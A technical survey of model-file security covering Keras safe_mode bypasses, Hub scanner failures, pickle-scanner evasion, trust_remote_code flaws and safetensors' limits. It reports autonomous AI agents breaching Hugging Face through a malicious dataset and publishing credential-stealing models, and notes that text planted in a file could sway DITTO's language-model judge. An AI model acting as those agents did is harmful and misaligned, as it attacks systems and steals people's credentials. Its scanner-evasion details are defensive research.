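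CERT/CC had reported more than a year earlier that the check did not cover older formats, in an April 2024 notice about CVE-2024-3660, the original problem with Lambda layers in versions before 2.13. Google did not consider the problem a vulnerability and thought the risk was sufficiently covered by TensorFlow's documentation, which equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. CERT/CC published the notice anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade. It also advised them to use the newer format for third-party models. Users who upgraded but kept loading third-party models in older formats remained exposed.

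Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, later called exploiting this gap a downgrade attack, because the attacker uses an older format to avoid a newer protection. Its researchers gave malicious `.h5` files to Google's TFLite Converter, which prepares models for phones and other small devices, and to Apache Beam, a data-processing tool. The code in the files ran in both tools. Both load Keras models for their users, who may never see the `safe_mode` setting.

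Keras's documentation stated that `safe_mode` applied only to the newer format, and the person who reported CVE-2025-9905 accepted that the behavior was in some sense intentional. The reporter also asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen when loading an `.h5` file with the setting on. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The test was small and informal, but the researchers were much better prepared than most Keras users.

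### Google and the Keras team disagree

Digregorio and colleagues first reported the problem to Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Google-affiliated projects. The team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", saying it did not consider `safe_mode` "reliable enough to be a security boundary". Developers treat any bypass of a security boundary as a vulnerability. The team had changed its view after the report that a file could switch safe mode off, and it conceded that the setting was perhaps poorly named. It added that it did not speak for the Keras team.

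The researchers emailed the address in Keras's security policy and got no reply, so they used GitHub's private reporting channel, where the Keras team acknowledged the concern. In version 3.11.3, `load_model` passes the safe mode setting to the legacy HDF5 loader, which now restricts Lambda layers as the `.keras` loader does.

Both positions are reasonable. Google's team was declining to promise that `safe_mode` would stop a determined attacker, and by then researchers had found several ways around it. The Keras team could close a very easy route for attackers without making that promise. However, Google's position is a problem for users, who still see a setting called "safe" and have no obvious way to learn that the security team doesn't rely on it. Google, which also assigns vulnerability numbers, did at least warn the public by giving this flaw one, with a severity of 7.3 out of 10.

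### Three ways to handle an old format

The reporter had proposed that Keras raise an error when someone loads an `.h5` file with `safe_mode` on. This would not have misled users or depended on the quality of the check. The reporter expected only minor compatibility problems, which seems optimistic. `safe_mode` is on by default, so a plain call to `load_model` would have failed for every `.h5` file, harmless or not. Many people would probably have turned the setting off, as library maintainers did when PyTorch restricted its loader.

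Skops had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-54886, in the feature that generates model cards, which are pages of documentation about a model. Skops may load the model to generate its card. If the file was a ZIP archive, Skops used its own loader with all its checks. Otherwise it switched without warning to joblib, a Python library whose files rely on pickle and can run code. Skops checked the file's contents and not its name, so an attacker could give a pickle file the `.skops` extension and joblib would still open it. Since version 0.13.0, Skops refuses to use joblib unless the user explicitly sets the `allow_pickle` option.

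Users who set `safe_mode=False` to get past an error are also consenting in a sense, but the setting is less informative than `allow_pickle`, which names the specific danger and has no other effect. Someone who wrote `safe_mode=False` to open an old file might leave it in the program, where it would also remove protection from every `.keras` file loaded later.

Keras instead extended its check to the older format, which kept most old files working without asking users anything. Only files with Lambda layers now fail. Skops could not easily have done the same, because its checks work on its own JSON descriptions and joblib files are pickles. Extending a check seems to suit an old format if the loader can identify and refuse the dangerous part, while asking for consent seems to suit one where code can appear almost anywhere.

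Digregorio and colleagues recommend that developers require users to enable insecure legacy options explicitly wherever possible, though they also praise the Keras team's choice. The main drawback of that choice is that developers have to add each new check to two loaders. NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* shows that this was still a problem in 2026. That release strengthened the checks on HDF5 files and applied them all to legacy `.h5` files too.

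### Flaws found in 2026

Researchers kept finding ways around `safe_mode`, which supports the Google team's doubts about it. Some flaws involved parts of the file that the setting had never covered. HDF5 lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) describes how an attacker could use this to make Keras read a private file on the victim's disk into the model's weights. To see the file's contents, the attacker would need access to the model's outputs or to a copy that the victim saved again. This worked with safe mode on because the setting governs how Keras rebuilds objects, not how it reads weights.

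Rapid7 explains that the first fix missed virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature that can draw data from other files. Keras blocked those in versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1.

Two other flaws involved layers that open models in different formats. One involved `TFSMLayer`, which loads a TensorFlow SavedModel from outside the `.keras` file. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), it did so even in safe mode, and an attacker's graph could then run when the victim used the model. Keras 3.12.1 does not restore this layer unless the user turns safe mode off.

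`TorchModuleWrapper` lets a PyTorch model serve as a Keras layer. To restore it, Keras calls PyTorch's `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, which turns off the protection of PyTorch's new default. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* reported this in versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2. The problem returned in a narrower form in July 2026. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) says a program could still trigger the unsafe loading by restoring the layer directly without first turning safe mode on. The entry's description calls version 3.15.0 vulnerable, but its version list gives 3.15.0 as the fix.

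OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) describes a closely related flaw. `load_model` blocked code in Lambda layers by default, but some other functions that rebuild layers, including one that copies a model already in memory, did not. If the program had not set safe mode, its value was neither true nor false, and the check for Lambda layers allowed their code to run. Keras fixed the flaw in versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0.

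Safe mode also does not stop files from exhausting the computer's memory. Rapid7 lists Keras versions up to 3.15.0 as vulnerable to a `.keras` file that makes the loader allocate memory without limit. An earlier fix covered only a separate tool for editing Keras files.

### What users expect from the setting

Digregorio and colleagues ran a survey to find out how much people trust settings like `safe_mode`, without telling participants that it was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, 53 had loaded or shared models before. Participants looked at four short scripts for loading a shared model, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

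| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Participants were right to feel more comfortable with `safe_mode` on, because it blocks stored bytecode. But only eight still raised code execution as a concern, including four cybersecurity specialists and four of the 44 participants from other fields.

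With the protection off, both frameworks can run arbitrary code from a file, yet far more participants worried about Keras. The names of the settings may explain part of this difference, since `safe_mode=False` sounds dangerous while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about what to load. The comparison is imperfect because, for the script with `weights_only` on, participants also learned that they would have to get the model's code separately, possibly from someone else, which may have made them less comfortable.

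The differences between on and off are unlikely to be due to chance. On a standard test for paired answers, the effect was large for Keras (0.87) and moderate for PyTorch (0.42). These results reveal little about how well the sample represents Keras and PyTorch users in general. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact with professionals, and nine of the 53 specialized in cybersecurity. The researchers call their findings indicative.

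### Old versions stay in use

Keras 3.9.0, released in March 2025, fixed the first bypass, but many downloads over the next three weeks were of older versions without the fix. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads in that period from PyPI, the main site for Python packages. Version 3.9.0 was the most downloaded, followed by two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000. No other release of Keras 3 passed 500,000.

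The download figures suggest that a good deal of software depends on Keras 2, though the researchers don't present them as proof of slow adoption. Download counts are a rough measure because automated systems install packages repeatedly, and many of those installations may never open a stranger's model.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), the record for the `.h5` flaw, lists only versions from 3.0.0 up to 3.11.3 as affected and does not mention Keras 2. But CERT/CC had already described the same gap in 2.13 and later versions. Someone running 2.15.0 who checked the list could easily conclude that the flaw did not affect them, although `safe_mode` appears to give them no protection against a malicious `.h5` file either.

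## The Hugging Face Hub: accepting and scanning older formats

Anyone can upload a pickle file to the Hugging Face Hub. Hugging Face scans these files instead of refusing them, and shows the results next to each one. The person downloading then decides whether to load the file.

Of the five major model hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face documents any scanning of uploads. PyTorch Hub, for example, fetches code from a GitHub repository and runs it without an automatic security check.

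### Why the Hub still accepts pickle

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an older page of the site's documentation, gives a practical reason for accepting pickle files. Pickle was the heavily used default format for PyTorch weights, and getting everyone to agree on a replacement would take time. A ban would have cut off existing models and made published research harder to reproduce, since reproducing it often means loading the original checkpoint with the original code. Digregorio and colleagues say that backward compatibility often comes before security elsewhere in machine learning too.

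The page describes safetensors as an experiment, so it was written before the format succeeded. Now that a replacement exists, there is less reason to accept new pickle files, but still as much reason to keep old ones. Hugging Face could leave existing pickle files online and refuse new ones.

Refusing pickle files would burden the publishers who still use them. Qin and colleagues counted 9,544 pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of them, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Companies of that size could presumably convert their files, but a researcher whose training program writes pickle might post the file on a site with no scanner instead.

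Hugging Face has been stricter with datasets. Its `datasets` library used to run Python loading scripts bundled with datasets. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, the company first required users' explicit consent and then removed the feature in version 4.0.0, in July 2025. A year later, an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's internal systems. One of its two ways in was a loader that ran remote code, so the company had evidently not removed every such loader from its own servers when it dropped the feature from the public library. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

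### How a scanner reads a pickle

According to JFrog, whose own scanner also runs on the Hub, Hugging Face built its pickle scanner, Picklescan, with Microsoft. Picklescan uses a standard Python module to list a pickle's instructions without executing them, then finds the import instructions and records which functions and classes they name. A GLOBAL instruction contains the name itself, but STACK_GLOBAL takes it from the stack, so a scanner has to work out which earlier instructions put it there.

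The scanner then compares the names with lists of safe and dangerous imports. The Hub displays the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face maintains the lists on a best-effort basis, warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", and leaves users to check that a file is safe.

A function's name often reveals little about what a file does with it. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches part of an object by name. Image-recognition models from the YOLO family use it to restore one of their layers, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. A denylist that includes `getattr` therefore flags harmless YOLO models, while omitting it can let attacks through.

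Pickle files can also import a function without naming it in an import instruction. Python's extension registry is a table that maps numbers to functions, and pickle has instructions that import by number. An attacker's file can first change the table so that a number maps to a dangerous function, then import the function by that number. Qin and colleagues wrote two attacks of this kind and tried them on three scanners. ModelScan, which uses a denylist, read both files but flagged neither. Fickling, which uses an allowlist, could not read them because of a bug. PickleScan, which combines the two kinds of list, flagged both, but only because it did not recognize the import of the module that manages the table.

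Scanners can also miss a pickle in an unfamiliar container. A model file often holds its pickle inside an archive, and a scanner has to find the pickle before it can read it. PyTorch's loader can open a pickle inside a TAR archive, for instance, but a scanner with its own search method may not look there. Qin and colleagues tested seven examples of such mismatches from earlier research, and none of the three scanners scanned any of them.

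Matching names works no better for TensorFlow models. Scanners recognize TensorFlow's ordinary functions for reading and writing files. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* describes a small model that the model hub's scanning did not flag. It instead used a function for building datasets to read a private file, then sent the contents to an outside server.

### Malicious files labeled "Safe"

In 2025, with Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested the Hub's scanners using the attacks they had developed against Keras and Skops. They uploaded the files undisguised, several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they added Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one or none.

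Four scanners examined the 11 files: Picklescan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. ClamAV found nothing in any file, and Picklescan classed every file as "not a pickle". The commercial scanners' results varied:

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Hub's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras file naming a system function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
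| Keras file that turns off safe mode | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Harmless Lambda layer (`.keras` and `.h5`) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (`.keras`) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (`.h5`) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer (`.keras` and `.h5`) | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Two malicious Skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
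| Malicious pickle with a `.skops` name | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The Hub labeled the two Skops files "Safe", although they could run an attacker's code. Hugging Face itself had introduced Skops as a secure way to share models, but none of the scanners supported the format. They returned "No issue" and "not a model". The Hub uses the most severe result from any scanner as its final label, so these results produced a "Safe" label even though the files had not been checked.

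Using the most severe result let Protect AI's scanner make up for JFrog's miss on the first Keras attack, which Protect AI had learned to detect after the flaw became public. But it also repeats every false alarm. JFrog's report described the harmless Lambda layers as containing malicious code even though they did nothing. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* presents JFrog's scanner as designed to reduce such false positives. In `.keras` files, Protect AI's scanner warned about the harmless layer and passed the one that opened a command shell.

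Picklescan missed the malicious pickle because of its file extension. It flagged the same file when the researchers uploaded it as `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` or `.onnx`, but reported "not a pickle" when the extension was `.json`, `.keras` or `.skops`. Some loaders ignore the file's name, so an attacker can choose an extension that Picklescan doesn't flag and the pickle can still load.

Eleven files are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail. But the attacks were public and unconcealed, so they should have been relatively easy to detect. The labels also matter to users, since 39 of 53 participants in the researchers' survey said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face.

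### The Hub's scanning since 2025

Since the test, Hugging Face has added another scanning partner, VirusTotal, a service that collects and analyzes malware. VirusTotal (2025) announced the collaboration in October 2025. It covers more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories on the Hub, according to Carreira and Quintero in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*. In 2026, HiddenLayer confirmed that Hugging Face uploads repository files to VirusTotal. A database of known malware helps when someone has already reported a file or its contents, but it is less likely to help with a new Skops exploit, which may consist of a few unusual entries in a JSON description.

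The Hub's labels still include many false alarms. Of the 9,544 recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues counted, 8,859 had a valid scan result: 5,840 were marked safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that use `getattr`. If a third of popular pickle files carry a caution label, users have little reason to pay attention to it.

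The other 685 pickle files had no valid result. They turned out to be harmless too, but a user could not have known that from the Hub.

Counts of malicious models differ enormously, mainly because people count different things. Protect AI's very high count covers every suspicious issue in 4.47 million model versions, while the three-month study's count of 91 covers only malicious models. Qin and colleagues found no malicious files among the 706 they inspected, but all of those came from repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, so the sample would miss attacks that few people had downloaded. For the GGUF format, Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports five malicious repositories in a scan of all 3.27 million public ones. Malicious model files seem to be rare, so most of the files that even a fairly accurate scanner flags will be harmless.

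### DITTO

Qin and colleagues built their scanner, DITTO, to judge how a pickle uses a function as well as which function it imports. DITTO works in three stages:

1. It starts the framework's normal loader, such as `torch.load`, and lets the loader find the pickle. Just before the pickle would run, DITTO diverts it to a simulated Pickle Machine. This avoids the container problem, because DITTO reads the same pickle that the framework would have run.
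2. The simulator carries out routine instructions but replaces risky imports, calls and changes with placeholders. Each placeholder records what the file tried to do and which earlier steps led to it. DITTO also tracks changes to the extension registry.
3. DITTO discards the steps that have no connection to anything risky, which removes about 87% of them on average. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, then reads the remaining steps and judges whether they look like normal model loading.

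The language model can detect that `getattr` fetches an ordinary layer method in a YOLO model, while in one of the malicious files it detects a function that executes the attacker's text as code.

To test DITTO, Qin and colleagues assembled PickleBench, a set of 959 benign and 92 malicious files. Most of the malicious ones came from the PickleBall study. They checked the labels first and found that one of PickleBall's 84 "malicious" models was harmless. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner managed to read:

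| Scanner | Files read | False alarms on benign files | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

PickleScan's 0% makes it look a little better than it is, because it could not read the seven malicious files in unrecognized containers and so did not classify them. Fickling flags nearly every file because its default allowlist permits only a few built-in Python types, and almost every real model uses others.

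At their PickleBench false-alarm rates, PickleScan would raise about 2,700 false alarms across the 9,544 popular pickle files, and DITTO would raise about 67. These projections are rough because PickleBench, by design, includes many files that the Hub's scanner had trouble with.

The results depend heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations whose payload did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. With the default model, DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them the model's reasoning described a harmless file but its verdict was "likely malicious".

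An attacker could also put text in the file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. An allowlist in a restricted loader does not have this weakness. DITTO is probably more useful for reducing the number of files that people have to review than as the only protection against untrusted files.

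### Code next to the weights

A pickle scanner checks only one kind of file, and a repository usually contains others. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of the Hub's trending list. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), it had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated that number. Its setup instructions included running a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. A safer weight format would not have helped, because the victims ran the malicious code themselves.

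Loading a model can also run code from its repository, even if the user doesn't start a script. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for using models, includes code for many architectures. A publisher who invents a new one can put its Python code in the repository and refer to it in the configuration file, `config.json`. Transformers runs that code only if the user allows it with the `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default.

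Turning on `trust_remote_code` gives the publisher much the same power as an unrestricted pickle. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered in November 2026. An AI agent published a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to code that stole credentials. With the setting on, that code ran before the library read any weights. Hours later, the same account posted a model with no weights, and the Hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

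### A configuration field that ran code

For about six months, a malicious `config.json` could run code even with `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces this vulnerability, CVE-2026-4372, to three design flaws that became dangerous together.

First, when Transformers read a configuration file, it copied nearly every field into an internal object, including private fields that only the library should set. One of these fields selects the software for attention, a central calculation in language models. Second, the library discarded the file's value for the public version of that setting but kept the value for the private one. Third, Transformers could download faster attention code from the Hub, and it ran that code without checking `trust_remote_code`. If the private field contained a repository's name, the library downloaded Python code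 from that repository and ran it. An attacker needed to add only one line to the configuration file, and the weights could be ordinary safetensors.

Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable, but only if the user has the optional `kernels` package installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto's narrower range seems more accurate, because Pluto traces the vulnerable code to a change in 4.56.0.

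The exposure was much smaller than suggested by the 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions often cited in reports of the flaw, including SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*. A victim had to have the `kernels` package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period according to Pluto Security, and also had to load a malicious model.

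Hugging Face fixed the flaw in Transformers 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, ten days after Pluto's report. The library now ignores the dangerous field and a similar one. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for optimized code from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto would have preferred an allowlist of permitted fields.

The release notes listed a security fix among routine changes, and the public vulnerability record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. The flaw came from a feature meant to improve speed and a configuration reader that accepted too much, not from compatibility with old models.

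### Checking one thing and loading another

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, also has a `trust_remote_code` setting. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced several ways around it to a single design mistake. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a model, but determined separately, in a later loading step, which code to run. If that step loaded code that the check had not covered, the code ran without permission.

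The flaws have three entries in the public vulnerability records:

- **CVE-2026-44827 (severity 8.8).** If the user did not ask for a custom pipeline (the code that runs a model's parts in order), Python represented the missing name as `None`. The loading step turned this into a file name, `None.py`, and ran any file in the repository with that name. The earlier check did not look for it.
- **CVE-2026-45804 (severity 7.5).** Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another. An attacker could change the repository between the two, so that the check saw a harmless configuration and the loader a malicious one.
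- **CVE-2026-44513 (severity 8.8).** This covers three related cases. In one, the user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, but the check searched only the first for custom code. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so the download step and its check never ran.

The attack that exploits the gap between the two requests is hard to aim at a particular person, because the gap was only about 0.3 seconds in testing and the victim must not already have the files. But the owner of a popular repository could briefly switch to a malicious version from time to time and attack whoever happened to be downloading.

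The `None.py` attack worked even on people who had not asked for a custom pipeline, so The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) is too narrow in describing the affected users as people who load custom pipelines. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in all three entries in Diffusers 0.38.0, released around May 1, 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* lists the earlier versions as vulnerable. The new version checks for permission when it loads the code, so taking a different route to the loading step no longer avoids the check.

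Zaban and Shani found a similar problem in Transformers that affects users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. In some cases, the library reads the configuration from one version of a repository but fetches the code from the latest version, so users could run code that differs from what they reviewed. Transformers prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw, and users can avoid it by specifying the exact version of the code.

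CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder mistake of the same kind, CVE-2026-80047. A model can include its own Python code for generating text. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of Transformers save that code to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. If the user refuses, the code does not run, but the file stays in Transformers' folder for downloaded code, and Transformers might load it later with a trusted model. Hugging Face had not released a fix when CERT/CC published its notice on September 1, 2026. CERT/CC advised users to check or clear the folder from time to time.

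## Safetensors and the limits of a data-only format

Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous code. In September 2022, it also released safetensors, a format it designed with no place for code, to replace pickle for storing PyTorch weights. Loading a safetensors file runs no code, but an attacker can still change the weights and produce a valid file.

### The layout of a file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the current specification, divides a file into three parts:

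1. The first eight bytes are a whole number that gives the length of the header.
2. The header is JSON text. For each tensor it gives a name, a number type, a shape (the size in each dimension) and two offsets, which mark where the tensor's numbers start and end in the data that follows. An optional entry called `__metadata__` can hold notes as plain strings.
3. The rest of the file is the numbers, one tensor after another with no gaps.

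Keras's JSON entries could name functions for the loader to call, but a safetensors entry has no field for this. Its number type must be one of 20 fixed options, such as `F32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the tensor's name is only a label. The library uses the entry's offsets to find the tensor's bytes and passes them to PyTorch or another framework with the type and shape.

The specification compares ten formats in a table it calls "very personal and probably biased". Safetensors falls short only on flexibility, the ability to store custom code and use it later. The table also lists HDF5 as safe, although Keras's `.h5` files could run code because Keras itself stored functions in them and then ran them. A program could in principle misuse the `__metadata__` strings in safetensors the same way, so the format's safety still depends on programs treating those strings as notes rather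 than code.

The layout also makes loading fast. A program can read the header and then only the tensor it needs, which is called lazy loading. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* describes how to get a model's list of tensors from a website by downloading only a small part of the file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* gives code for loading part of a single tensor, which helps when several graphics processors (GPUs) share a model. The format cut the loading time of BLOOM, a large language model, from ten minutes to 45 seconds on eight GPUs.

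Some of the format's rules limit memory use. The header cannot exceed 100 megabytes, and two tensors cannot share the same bytes. Without the second rule, a small file could declare thousands of large tensors that all point to the same data, and a program might run out of memory copying them.

### A change that passes every check

A very small file shows what the format cannot detect. Suppose it holds one tensor, named `test`, which is a 2×2 grid of the 32-bit numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each number takes four bytes, so the data takes 16 bytes. The header is `{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`, which is 60 characters long. The official library adds four spaces to make the length a multiple of eight.

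| Position in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Bytes 1–8 | The number 64, the length of the header |
| Bytes 9–72 | The JSON header and four spaces |
| Bytes 73–76 | 1.0, stored as the byte values 0, 0, 128 and 63 |
| Bytes 77–88 | 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 |

One bit of each number records its sign. For the first number, this is the highest bit of byte 76. Flipping that bit changes the byte from 63 to 191 and the number from 1.0 to −1.0.

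docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, a copy of the official library's source code at version 0.7.0, shows how the library checks a file when someone opens it:

- The header must be no longer than the limit and must fit inside the file.
- The header must be valid JSON with the expected fields.
- The first tensor must start at offset 0, and each later one must start where the previous one ended.
- The shape and number type must match the space set aside. Here, four numbers of 32 bits need 16 bytes, and the offsets run from 0 to 16.
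- The three parts must fill the file exactly. Here, 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes.

The altered file passes all of these checks because they concern its structure, and the change affected only a value. The library then returns a tensor containing −1.0 without warning. The checks would catch a download that stopped early, since the file would be shorter than 88 bytes.

Neither the safetensors specification nor the source code includes a checksum. The developers of Burn, a machine-learning framework, corrected their documentation on this point, and their commit message in Tracel AI's *New default recorder* states that "safetensors does not have any checksum for data validation". According to the specification, the library also does not check tensor values, so they may include infinity or "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation.

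A checksum would catch an accidental flip of this kind. Hugging Face explains in the specification why it chose JSON, but not why it left out a checksum. The most likely reason is simplicity. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls the format "intentionally simple". Speed could be part of it, because checking a whole file means reading all of it, which defeats lazy loading, but a separate checksum for each tensor would avoid most of that extra reading. Compatibility is not a convincing reason either, since the program writing the file could put optional checksums in `__metadata__`, where existing readers would accept them as ordinary strings.

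Safetensors was also not meant to detect altered weights. Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* defines "safe" to mean that a model file cannot take over the user's computer. One wrong sign among billions of weights would probably make no visible difference, but the Phi-2 backdoor required changing only about 5,600 numbers.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Before making safetensors a default, Hugging Face wanted an outside review. It arranged one with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two consultants from Trail of Bits examined the library from March 20 to 24, 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, none of high severity:

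| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| The library did not compare the tensors' offsets with the length of the data | Medium | Rejects files with extra data |
| Calculations of tensor size could overflow | Medium | Added checks |
| The library accepted tensors with no elements | Informational | Banned them, then reversed the ban |
| Requests for part of a tensor could go beyond its edges | Low | Added checks |
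| The tests included too few hostile files | Medium | Added tests |
| Saving could crash on malformed metadata | Informational | Removed the cause |
| The rules for the JSON header were incomplete | Low | Improved the documentation |
| The converter for PyTorch files could run an attacker's code | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation step |
| The Python package did not restrict the versions of other software it used | Low | Added restrictions |
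| The library did not check for infinity or "not a number" | Informational | Documented this |

The loader's flaws could mostly crash a program or make it behave incorrectly, not give an attacker control. This was partly because Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. The auditors found that the core library never used Rust's option to bypass those protections.

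EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That was a fair description of the format and its loader, but EleutherAI's list of important findings left out the converter, which could run arbitrary code when given a malicious pickle file.

After a follow-up review in April, the auditors counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. For three of the nine, Hugging Face only changed documentation or added a warning. For example, the auditors had pointed out that JSON's rules do not define how a program should handle a header with the same tensor name twice. Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, while a popular Go reader keeps the first, so one file could give different weights in different programs. According to the auditors, the official library rejected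 such files. The specification now forbids duplicate names, with a warning that some other readers may accept them.

### Files that are valid in two formats

The missing check on the data's length had the most serious consequences. The library confirmed that the tensors followed one another without gaps, but not that the last one ended at the end of the file, so anyone could append data to a safetensors file and it would still load.

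This made it easy to create polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. Some formats, including ZIP and PDF, allow unrelated data before their own contents, so an attacker could append a file in one of these formats to a safetensors file. Because `.keras` files are ZIP archives, a single file could hold a clean model for programs that read safetensors and a backdoored one for programs that read Keras files. A company might test the clean model and then run the backdoored one with different software.

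Dahlgren and colleagues made working polyglots that combined safetensors with Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords, a TensorFlow data format. They included all four in their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

Hugging Face fixed the problem by making the library reject trailing data. The tests in version 0.7.0 include a valid file with extra text added at the end, which the library must refuse to open. The fix did not have to break ordinary models, because a normal safetensors file has nothing after its last tensor.

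The specification states that requiring every byte of data to belong to a tensor "prevents the creation of polyglot files". This seems too strong, because a tensor can contain any bytes. An attacker could presumably satisfy the rule by declaring the second file as an extra tensor. That tensor would be easier to find, since its name would appear in the header, and a program written for a fixed set of tensors might reject it.

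The auditors also described a method that works without trailing data. Many formats begin with fixed identifying bytes, and an attacker can choose a header length whose bytes match them. The limit on header size rules this out for some formats but not all.

### The ban on empty tensors

A tensor with the shape 2×0 has two rows and no columns, so it contains no numbers. The auditors recommended rejecting such tensors because the format's documentation didn't mention them, and two programs might handle them differently. Hugging Face adopted the ban and then reversed it, because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain empty tensors.

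The safetensors specification now explicitly allows empty tensors for compatibility, because the main tensor libraries treat them as valid, although it describes them as not very useful. This at least removes the ambiguity that worried the auditors. Allowing them probably did little to weaken security, since the audit finding was only informational and an empty tensor holds no data for an attacker to use.

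### The advice to add an identifying marker and a version number

Safetensors has no magic bytes, the fixed bytes at the start of many file formats that let programs recognize a file without relying on its name. Magic bytes are also called a file signature, but they are unrelated to digital signatures. A Safetensors file begins with the length of its header, which varies from file to file. The format also has no version number.

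Dahlgren and colleagues recommended adding a marker and a version number "before wider adoption across the community". The marker makes polyglots harder to construct because the file cannot begin with another format's opening bytes. The version number lets programs tell old files from new ones if developers later change the format.

Hugging Face didn't follow this advice. The specification as revised after the audit, copied in Hugging Face's *safetensors*, and the current version both put the header length first and include no version field. The auditors' follow-up review does not cover the advice because it was not one of the ten numbered findings. The specification gives no reason for the omission.

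Compatibility would be a good reason not to add a marker now. Existing readers would interpret an eight-letter marker as a header length far above the limit and reject the file. The change would have been much easier in early 2023, when fewer people used safetensors. According to EleutherAI, the developers planned to release version 1.0 "in the near future", but later releases still had numbers such as 0.7.0. Version 1.0 would have been a natural time for an incompatible change.

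A version number could go in `__metadata__` without breaking anything, but old readers would ignore it and could still misread files in a newer version of the format.

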